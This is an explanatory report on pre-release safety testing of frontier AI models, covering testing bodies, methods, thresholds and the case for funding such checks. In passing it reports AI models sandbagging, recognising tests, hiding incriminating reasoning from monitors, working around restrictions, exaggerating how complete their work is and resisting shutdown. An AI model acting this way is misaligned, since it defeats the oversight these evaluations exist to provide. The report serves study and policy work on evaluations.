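# Pre-release safety checks for AI systems, and whether funding them reduces catastrophic risk

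## What pre-release safety checks are and who carries them out

A pre-release safety check is any test or review of an AI model done before the public can use it. Researchers usually call it a pre-deployment evaluation. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these checks on their own models, and for some releases they let outside bodies run others. The checks cover many topics, including how a chatbot talks to a teenager about dieting. This report is about the checks for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

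Pre-release safety checks are a recent practice. A small team now called METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, a nonprofit) published its first evaluation in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they test for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

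### Which models and which dangers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. No fixed score defines the frontier because it moves with every strong release, but developers train many models and need a way to decide which ones to assess in depth. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how they choose. Some companies skip the in-depth assessment for models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless a model has a worrying speciality, such as training mostly on biological sequences. Staff also consider whether the company plans the model as a major launch, whether its design brings large gains in efficiency, and what kinds of input it can take. If they expect the model to stay well below the frontier on broad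 tests of reasoning, they usually treat this early screening as sufficient.

For models that qualify, the checks focus on a few ways AI could cause a catastrophe. METR found that the most common across the twelve policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Several policies also cover loss of control, though they use different names for it.

The biological worry is mostly that AI could supply expertise that attackers lack. Many dangerous facts are already in textbooks, and the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is a long series of steps that fail in ways a beginner can't diagnose. A patient, knowledgeable AI assistant might get someone with an undergraduate science degree through those steps. A stronger model might also replace the rare specialist that a capable, well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. Chemical weapons raise the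 same two possibilities, and developers often test for biological and chemical risks together.

In cybersecurity, the fear is that an AI system could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks faster and on a larger scale than human attackers can. The same skill lets defenders find and fix the flaws first, so it is hard to define when it counts as dangerous.

Loss of control does not require a malicious user. In this scenario, a model that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems acts against their intentions and hides it. Automated AI research belongs in the same category because a model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors, leaving people less time to test each one.

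When a check has to happen depends on the route to harm. An amateur who wants help with a pathogen usually needs public access to the model, so a developer can test for that risk close to release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model could do damage earlier if it deceives its developers or if a foreign intelligence service steals its files, so checks for those risks need to start well before release.

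### The kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and by purpose. One method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, that testers can run on different models. In another, red-teaming, experts act as attackers and look for flaws. In a third, the controlled trial, testers split volunteers into groups, give the model to only some groups, and compare the groups' progress.

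The taxonomy sorts checks by purpose and starts with "maximal capability evaluations", which measure the most a model can do, such as whether it can find unknown software flaws. Testers run them before the developer adds protections. They use every aid a real adversary might have, such as careful prompts, software tools, extra training and more computing time. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a strong model look weak. After release, thousands of users start finding better prompts, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

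In a safeguard test, experts try to get prohibited help from a model after its protections are in place. They often use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. Some tests look for a single jailbreak that works on every prohibited subject, and others focus on one subject, such as pathogen design. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so testers should repeat the test when the developer trains the model further or connects a new tool to it.

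An uplift study measures how much a model affects a person's performance on a task. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group works through steps of a pathogen protocol with the model and another works through them with only web search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

The taxonomy has no separate class for behaviour tests, also called propensity evaluations, which look at what a model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it lies about its work, cheats on a task or oversteps its permissions. Developers have since put a lot of effort into them. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the tester learns little about how it will behave elsewhere. Capability tests have a related weakness called sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

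How deeply a model is tested depends on how close it seems to being dangerous. The least demanding approach is a relative assessment, which compares the new model with one already judged acceptable and takes days. Anthropic relied on this approach in July 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as troubleshooting in a wet lab, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Threat simulation, in which people or models act out a long stretch of an attack under safe conditions, gives the most direct evidence, but it takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically for the whole field rather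 than for every release. These timings are the industry's description of its own practices in 2025, and they show how little time a release schedule leaves for checks.

### One model from snapshot to release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes the pre-release safety checks in enough detail to follow them in order.

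Anthropic started with the standing list of threat scenarios in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. It saved snapshots of the model at successive points in training and tested several of them. One was a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic used this version for much of the biology testing because a model that refuses a task gets a low score even if it could have done it.

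In the capability tests that followed, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, a harmless task that stood in for a harmful design problem. Automated tasks covered virology and the design of biological sequences, and one of them included scores from 57 human participants for comparison. In cyberattack testing, the model had to build working exploits for known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

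Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research-engineering tests, so the company no longer ran them. Instead, it judged the model's ability to do AI research mostly by what staff noticed while using the model for their daily work. They found that it stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

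To check the model's behaviour, Anthropic ran an automated audit, searched training data for signs of cheating, and monitored the model's use inside the company. Developers often use a model internally before any public release. The monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered. In-house and external safeguard testers also attacked the filters on Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity filters use a probe that reads the model's internal activity and flags suspicious traffic, and a separate model then helps decide whether to block it.

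Next the company compared the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared have such thresholds, and most describe them in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. Its higher one, CB-2, is the ability to replace the scarce experts that a novel weapon would require. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is either a model that could substitute for all of its research staff at competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

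Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the CB-1 threshold and judged it short of the other two. It placed the model in the lower of two cyber tiers, though approaching the upper one. These were judgement calls. On the automated tests that bear on CB-2, the model exceeded two of the three levels Anthropic had set in advance as notable. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, largely because human testers reported few new ideas, poor strategic sense, and errors that only an expert would catch. That conclusion may well be right, and Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about it, but a threshold written in prose leaves the developer plenty of room to decide whether a model has crossed it.

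METR, an outside organization, also had access to the model for ten business days. It received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and written answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to check whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

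After the checks, the company decides whether and how to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most companies separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and that some also have a named executive or committee, rather than the assessors, make the final decision and answer for the remaining risk. Anthropic chose the split release, with the tighter filters on the public version.

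A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. It is the main public record of a pre-release check, but the company being checked writes it, so some outsiders review the cards themselves. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not assess the models.

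OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's release, describes a check at an earlier stage, before the company's own staff could use the model. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at that level even for use inside the company, so Astra had to pass a behaviour evaluation first. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available internally as a coding agent.

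### Who does the testing

Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations of the September model. Developers have the advantage of knowing the model, having the computing power, and being able to test for months before anyone else sees it. But they also want to release it, which creates a conflict of interest. Separating the assessors from the builders reduces that conflict, although the same company still pays both groups.

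Developers also hire outside specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped build some of the virology tests that Anthropic uses, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished sequences that could not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI worked with the security firm Gray Swan on attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages and documents.

An outside evaluator is a nonprofit, company or public institute that tests models it did not build. One such evaluator, METR, concentrates on what models can do on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. It takes no payment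 for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models. Apollo Research, in London, is known for testing how models behave, especially whether they deceive the people overseeing them.

Governments also have institutes that test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. At the end of September 2026, the Trump administration officially renamed AI "super intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and the centre is now the Center for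 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published testing carries the name CAISI.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, which matters when a realistic test would contain secrets. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not listed. CAISI's standing in government may be changing. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move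 to the White House.

The American centre works through voluntary agreements, and the British institute also depends on developers for early access. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What testers get to see

The most basic form of access is the ordinary interface, where a tester sends prompts and reads answers much as a customer would. This is adequate for testing safeguards, since they have to work against people with roughly the same access. It is misleading for testing capabilities, because when the model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it could have done the task.

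Some checks therefore use a version of the model meant to answer without refusing, which Anthropic calls helpful-only and the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal. This version approximates what an attacker would have after a successful jailbreak, or after stealing the model and retraining it. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The approximation is imperfect. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot still declined some biology tasks, and the company suspects that some weaknesses its testers saw were worse in that version than in the released model.

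A further level of access lets testers read the model's reasoning. Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. A tester who can read the full text is better able to tell whether a model failed a task on purpose, and may notice when it writes that the task looks like a test. METR had this access for Mythos 5.1. It may be becoming less useful, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than the previous model did and is less likely to include incriminating material.

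Good access to a model is less useful than it seems if evaluators cannot test the version that is released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute tested the model's safeguards but could not verify their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that this was a problem because the public had only OpenAI's word that the last fixes worked.

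### How the practice grew

METR keeps a dated list of its reports on particular models, which gives a rough picture of how outside testing developed.

| Year | With the developer | Without the developer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | GPT-4 and Claude |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek and Qwen |
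| 2026, to September | 2 | 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Almost seventeen months passed between the first report and the second, after which reports appeared much more often. All three reports made without a developer's involvement concern Chinese models. The dates are publication dates, and some are well after the model's release. GPT-4o, for example, came out in May 2024, and METR published its report on it in August. An entry marked as a partnership therefore doesn't prove that the testing took place before release.

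The drop in 2026 doesn't mean METR was doing less. The list leaves out its work on Mythos 5.1. From February to March and from August to October, METR also ran broader exercises that examined the risks inside AI companies and were not tied to a single launch.

### The grantmaker's vocabulary

METR depends on donors because it declines payment from the companies it assesses. The rest of the subject is hard to follow without knowing a few terms that donors in this field take from economics and philanthropy.

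A marginal grant is the next sum given, judged by what happens only because of it. If an evaluator already employs thirty people and the grant pays for one more, the marginal effect is whatever that person adds, which may be far more or far less than the average employee adds.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. If a developer would have paid for the same virology test anyway, the grant only changed who paid for it.

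Tractability is how much of a problem each extra unit of effort or money solves. Paying for better elicitation is tractable if two more engineers can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed, but much less so if the developer won't give them access to the model.

Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem already gets from others. If no company or government funds a test for slow, well-hidden sabotage, that test is more neglected than a coding benchmark that every developer runs for its launch announcement.

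## The argument that paying for checks lowers catastrophic risk

A grant for pre-release safety checks pays for testers, tests and computing time, which can reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly. For that to happen, a developer has to build a dangerous model. The grant has to produce a check that would not otherwise exist, or make one better than it would have been. The check then has to find the danger, someone with the power to act has to act on the finding, and the action has to prevent at least some of the harm.

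If any one of these steps fails, the grant achieves nothing by this route, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

### The chain in numbers

The whole argument fits on one line:

Risk reduction = D × G × T × A × M − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Chance that a dangerous model arrives | 5% |
| G | Chance that an adequate check on it exists only because of the grant | 1% |
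| T | Chance that the check detects the danger | 50% |
| A | Chance that someone able to act does so | 40% |
| M | Share of the harm that the action averts | 30% |
| F | Added risk from false reassurance | see below |

The values are unmeasured guesses, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each is conditional on the steps above it having happened, so T is the chance of detection once a dangerous model exists and the grant has paid for a check on it. The harm in M is the harm the model would do if its developer released it as usual, without that check.

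Before the subtraction, the five values multiply to 0.00003, a reduction of 0.003 percentage points, or 30 chances in a million. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that reduction would save 300 lives on average. Whether that is good value depends on what the grant cost and what else the money could have done.

If detection falls from 50% to 10%, the result also falls by a factor of five, to 0.0006 percentage points. The grant still looks mildly useful until the subtraction is included.

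False reassurance happens when a dangerous model passes the check and people then use it more freely than they would have used an untested one. The developer might loosen a filter, or a customer might connect the model to systems the customer would otherwise have kept separate. One way to write this is F = D × G × (1 − T) × R × H, where R is the chance that a pass makes people less careful and H is the extra harm that follows, as a share of the original harm. The next table gives the results in chances per million.

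| Detection (T) | R and H | Gain | False reassurance (F) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% and 10% | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| 10% | 20% and 10% | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 50% | 50% and 30% | 30 | 37.5 | −7.5 |

In the second row, a weak test turns a small benefit into a small harm, even though people react to a pass in the same way. Given those reactions, the grant neither raises nor lowers risk when the check catches about one dangerous model in seven. In the third row, the test is as good as before, but people trust it too much.

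D and G appear in both the gain and the loss, so they affect the size of the result but not its sign. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is very likely has more reason to care about testing, but no more reason to think that testing helps. Whether it helps depends on how good the test is and what people do when a model passes or fails.

The inputs also tend to be negatively correlated. A developer that would delay a launch over a bad result would probably have paid for a decent test anyway, so a high A tends to come with a low G. A grant can make more difference at a careless developer, but that developer is less likely to act on the result. Anyone who picks an optimistic value for each input separately will overestimate the product.

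### How detection improves or fails

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the detection step. They put danger on a single scale and give testers a detection rate at each level of it, which is higher where the tests are better. If a model's true danger goes past some threshold, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

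P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where r(u) is the detection rate at danger level u, and the integral runs from the threshold up to the model's true level. Put simply, each well-tested stretch of the scale beyond the threshold is another chance to notice.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. A modest testing programme has a rate of 0.5 throughout. By the time models reach level 10, the chance that it has missed the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. Now suppose nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, so the rate drops to 0.1 from there. The chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.9), or about 41%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of a miss is at least 67%.

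These figures are also illustrations, and the model leaves out false alarms and counts late detection as detection. In the 41% case, testers who notice the crossing do so more than one full step late on average, too late to help with the release that crossed the line. Donors can still learn from the model that another test of abilities that existing tests already cover well adds little, while a first decent test for the next level of danger can add a lot. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the money between tests near the current frontier and harder ones, because a programme with only the hardest tests gives no warning until the danger has arrived.

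### Commitments that tie action to measurement

The step from detection to action often looks like the weakest in the chain. A developer that finds a problem a week before launch has customers waiting and competitors close behind, which makes it harder to delay. With if-then commitments, developers try to decide how they will respond to a problem before anyone knows which launch it will affect.

Holden Karnofsky, who once ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They take the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. In his example about weapons of mass destruction, the trigger, or tripwire, is a model that could give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making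 and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model crosses that line may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's files where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

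Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether such a model is coming can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks it is a year away can expect serious protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never exist can expect to pay only for a few tests. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, adds that measurable thresholds let developers put protections in place before the risk arrives, without requiring them for models that are plainly harmless.

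All of this makes action depend on measurement. Karnofsky's ideal measurement would be an uplift study in which volunteers try to build and release a real weapon, which is impossible. Testers can replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless substitute that is about as hard to work with, but such trials are slow and expensive. Another option is to have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, see which steps the expert's advice helps with most, and write quick automated tests from the transcripts. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and used questions that were strictly easier than the dangerous task. Commitments made up for this imprecision by triggering protections early.

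Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was an if-then commitment of this kind. In February 2026 the company removed the policy's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains why he had pushed for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would, on paper, have required a pause, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its assessors working under that pressure.

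A and T are therefore not independent in the chain. A commitment with drastic consequences makes a company more likely to act on a finding once it admits to it, but less likely to admit to one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept this reasoning somewhat reluctantly. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody expects the company to keep. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

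Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. He believes it led Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because the goal was public and many teams had to cooperate to reach it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but the goal was at least ambitious and achievable. The requirements attached to the higher thresholds, such as protecting a model's files from the best-resourced governments, were not achievable in the time available. If that pattern holds, test results are most likely to lead to action when the action is feasible, and feasible action may prevent only a modest share of the harm.

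### Effects beyond a single release

So far the grant has paid for a check on one model, but much of the case for funding this work concerns effects beyond that model.

Any tester can copy a better elicitation method. In the numerical example, the grant had a 1% chance of creating a check that worked half the time. A method that raised detection by half a percentage point in every check that would have happened anyway would reduce risk by the same amount, 0.003 percentage points. Half a point is a modest gain to expect from good research, provided that testers adopt it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025, made this kind of argument. The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, worried that testing was too immature to do what governments and companies expected of it. It offered money for harder tests, better access for outside evaluators, and research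 on basic questions such as how much a model improves when users give it better tools.

Published results can also change minds outside the company. Many disputes about AI risk are about what models can do, and Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* argues that better tests could settle some of them. When a reader objected that company safety frameworks are "safety-washing", an Open Philanthropy staff member replied that companies were not the main audience for the results and that voluntary frameworks should not decide releases in the long run.

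Funding checks could also reduce risk through standards. METR told the US government that developers can't coordinate on common tests by themselves, and asked it to have NIST lead the writing of narrow standards for how and when to measure dangerous capabilities. A standard needs a working test to refer to, so a grant that pays for that test may shape checks even at companies that would have refused to deal with the donor.

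Better forecasts are the least certain of these benefits. Testers might see early, harmless signs of a dangerous ability, which would give everyone time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that this works only if the early signs exist, testers can measure them, and they appear well before the danger does. A single advance in training could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

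All these routes can affect more models than a single check does, but they also have more steps. Somebody has to read the published result, turn it into a rule or a habit, and apply it to the model that matters. A donor who counts these indirect benefits should discount them for those steps as well.

### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability (ruling a risk in) than to show that it doesn't (ruling it out). If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, testers know it can do at least that. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it.

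Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI risk. They argue that however hard testers try, they have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Models that failed a task almost completely have sometimes succeeded with new tools.

Passing a safety check can be weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches half of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2.6%. If the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, a pass lowers it to about 4.5%.

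Showing that a model poses a catastrophic risk is also difficult, because testers almost never test the catastrophe itself. A model that can answer hard virology questions may not be able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. For a time, developers could avoid this problem by relying on easy tests, since a model that fails at something simpler than building a weapon is unlikely to be much help in building one. They can't make that argument about models that pass the easy tests, and no other argument has replaced it.

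Karnofsky calls the result a "grey zone". Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks he and others were wrong to expect a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent harm and clearly enough to persuade governments. A company may add a filter because it can't rule out a danger, but a government is unlikely to stop a release for that reason. This is why Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough to show that a risk is real.

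This objection is more serious for some dangers than for others. For misuse, testers need to find only what attackers would find, not everything a model could do. They also have some advantages, including access to helpful-only versions and the ability to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, at least against amateurs, as long as nobody steals the model. They think current testing falls well short of that standard, and they are less hopeful about attackers with a government's resources.

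The objection is harder to answer for loss of control. A model acting on its own could use abilities that testers missed or that it hid by sandbagging, and it might do damage before any pre-release check takes place. Testers can give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen. If it misbehaves, they learn something important, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. There is no good general reply to this part of the objection, only the partial one that catching even some dangerous models is worth paying for, as long as nobody treats the others as safe. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, states that it does not aim to designate any system "safe".

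### Whether checks give cover to reckless releases

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, goes further and argues that outside testing does harm. The adviser thinks that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to prove it safe. In his view, outside evaluation reverses this burden of proof, because the company may proceed unless someone else proves the technology dangerous. The company also decides who gets access and under what conditions, so evaluators have reason to stay on good terms with it. He says insiders told him they couldn't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. He also argues that the public sees a list of respected testers and assumes someone is in charge.

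He also points to a gap in the evaluators' own reasoning. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains how the organization's work is supposed to reduce risk. The assumptions he quotes from it include that regulations demand independent audits and action after worrying results. He replies that no such regulation exists. That is too strong, and commenters immediately named laws in the European Union, California and New York, though this doesn't settle what those laws require in practice.

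In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht raises a subtler version of the worry. He considers a case where a company publishes an alarming test result, releases the model anyway and nothing bad follows. If the danger was real, the release was a scandal. If it wasn't, the testers have lost some credibility, and opponents of regulation will remember. Either way, people get used to ignoring the results. Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same finding, because worried readers notice that the model schemed against its operators while sceptics notice that the testers had set it up to do so.

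The main dispute is over what would happen without the tests. Outside testing could well be a harmful substitute if the alternative were a cautious government demanding proof of safety, but it does little harm if the alternative is the same release with less evidence. Another commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* described a chicken-and-egg problem in which lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, while creating an agency with broad powers to work out the details later takes far more political will. On that view, grants for evaluators make it easier to pass the rules the essay calls for.

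This seems the better guess about the near future, since companies released powerful models before outside evaluators existed. But it doesn't address Leicht's concern, which is about habits that form over many releases. He wants each evaluation to lead to a plain recommendation from the testers or a neutral body, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits, so that outsiders can check later who was right. He also wants more distance between evaluators and the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluation, because the same donors often fund both. A donor can act on both suggestions by attaching conditions to a grant, which would make F in the formula smaller.

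### Whether hard tests help developers build stronger models

Developers can use a difficult, well-scored set of tasks to find a model's weaknesses and check whether a change helped, so a donor who funds a test of dangerous ability may also be helping developers increase that ability. The worry is greatest for tests of AI research skill. Open Philanthropy wanted more of these tests because automated research could speed up AI development beyond what society can handle, but it acknowledged that developers have strong commercial reasons to improve the same skill.

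Its request for proposals cites FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a good example of a challenging test. Models scored under 2% when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran that test itself and had access to the problems. This shows how easily a company can get access to a test meant to measure its models, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

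Test builders can keep some of the tasks private, as the request for proposals recommends, or give companies an overall judgement without scores for each item. But other researchers can't check or reuse a test they can't see, and reuse was one of the main reasons to fund it. The objection is also weaker where developers already have good measures of their own. They spend heavily on tests of coding and research ability, so one more from a nonprofit probably changes little. They have less reason to build a test of some rare biological skill, so a grant for one would be more likely to give them a new target, though they also have less reason to train towards it. On balance, the objection looks like a reason to be careful about which tests to publish, but a weak reason not to fund testing.

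### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

The last objection is that, even if everything above is true, the money could do more good elsewhere. The ControlAI adviser would rather donors paid to inform lawmakers and the public about extinction risk, and suggests his own organisation as a good place to start. A commenter calls it nearly "unassailable" that the money spent on METR and Apollo would have done more at Palisade, a group whose work includes a report on models resisting shutdown. Neither gives a figure. METR itself, in its advice to the US government, listed better information security ahead of testing standards among its priority actions, because a developer that can't prevent theft may lose the choice of when and how to release a model.

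In the formula, laws and public pressure mostly raise A, the chance that somebody acts. Security raises M, because withholding a model averts little harm if thieves already have a copy. Since the terms multiply, a 10% relative improvement in any of them has the same effect. Raising the chance of action from 40% to 44% does as much as raising the chance of detection from 50% to 55%, so the better grant is for whichever improvement costs less.

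Testing and regulation therefore also make each other more valuable. The adviser is right that tests do little by this route if nobody acts on the results. But a law restricting dangerous models also requires some way to identify them, unless it restricts all models, which is roughly what he wants. Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak protections suggests a similar link between testing and safeguards, since the company's researchers prioritized that work largely because a commitment tied to capability thresholds required it.

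Unlike testing, alignment research can lower risk even if companies ignore warnings. It tries to make models behave as intended, and if it succeeds, it lowers D, the chance that a dangerous model arrives at all. A donor who expects developers to ignore bad test results should therefore prefer to fund alignment research, even if each unit of progress costs much more.

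## Experiments that measure dangerous capabilities

Testers rely first on capability tests to catch a dangerous model. These tests are experiments, and they go wrong in the usual ways. The tasks may be too easy, the sample may be too small, or the test may measure something other than the dangerous capability.

### How testers build a capability test

Testers start from a threat scenario, a specific account of who might use the model to do what. For example, OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

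Testers can't try a cyberattack on a real company, so they look for the bottleneck that would stop most attackers. Many cyber tests are short puzzles that need a single skill, such as spotting the flaw in one program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks. An attacker has to keep a plan going for that long and recover when parts of it fail.

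Testers then need an environment where a model can attempt the task without hurting anyone. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to work through alone. In an earlier range, The Last Ones, the full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute left a weak route for models to find. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no such route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

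Without a human baseline, testers can rank models against each other but can't tell whether the best one is more useful than a competent intruder. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. For the shorter cyber tasks described in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third and relies on experts' guesses for the rest.

Evaluators can count only complete successes or also give credit for partial progress. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Partial credit gives earlier warning, because a model that regularly gets two-thirds of the way may need only a small improvement to finish.

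The last step is to compare the result with a threshold, which requires someone to decide, for example, whether a simulated network counts as "well-defended".

### Why weak elicitation hides danger

Elicitation comes after building the environment and before scoring the result. Mistakes at this step can't give a model abilities it lacks, so they mostly make it look less capable than it is. For example, a model may fail at a task it can do because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little computing time.

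AISI's shorter cyber tasks are an unusually clean example of how a limit on each attempt can lower a model's score. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit and changed nothing else, the model also solved the sixth every time.

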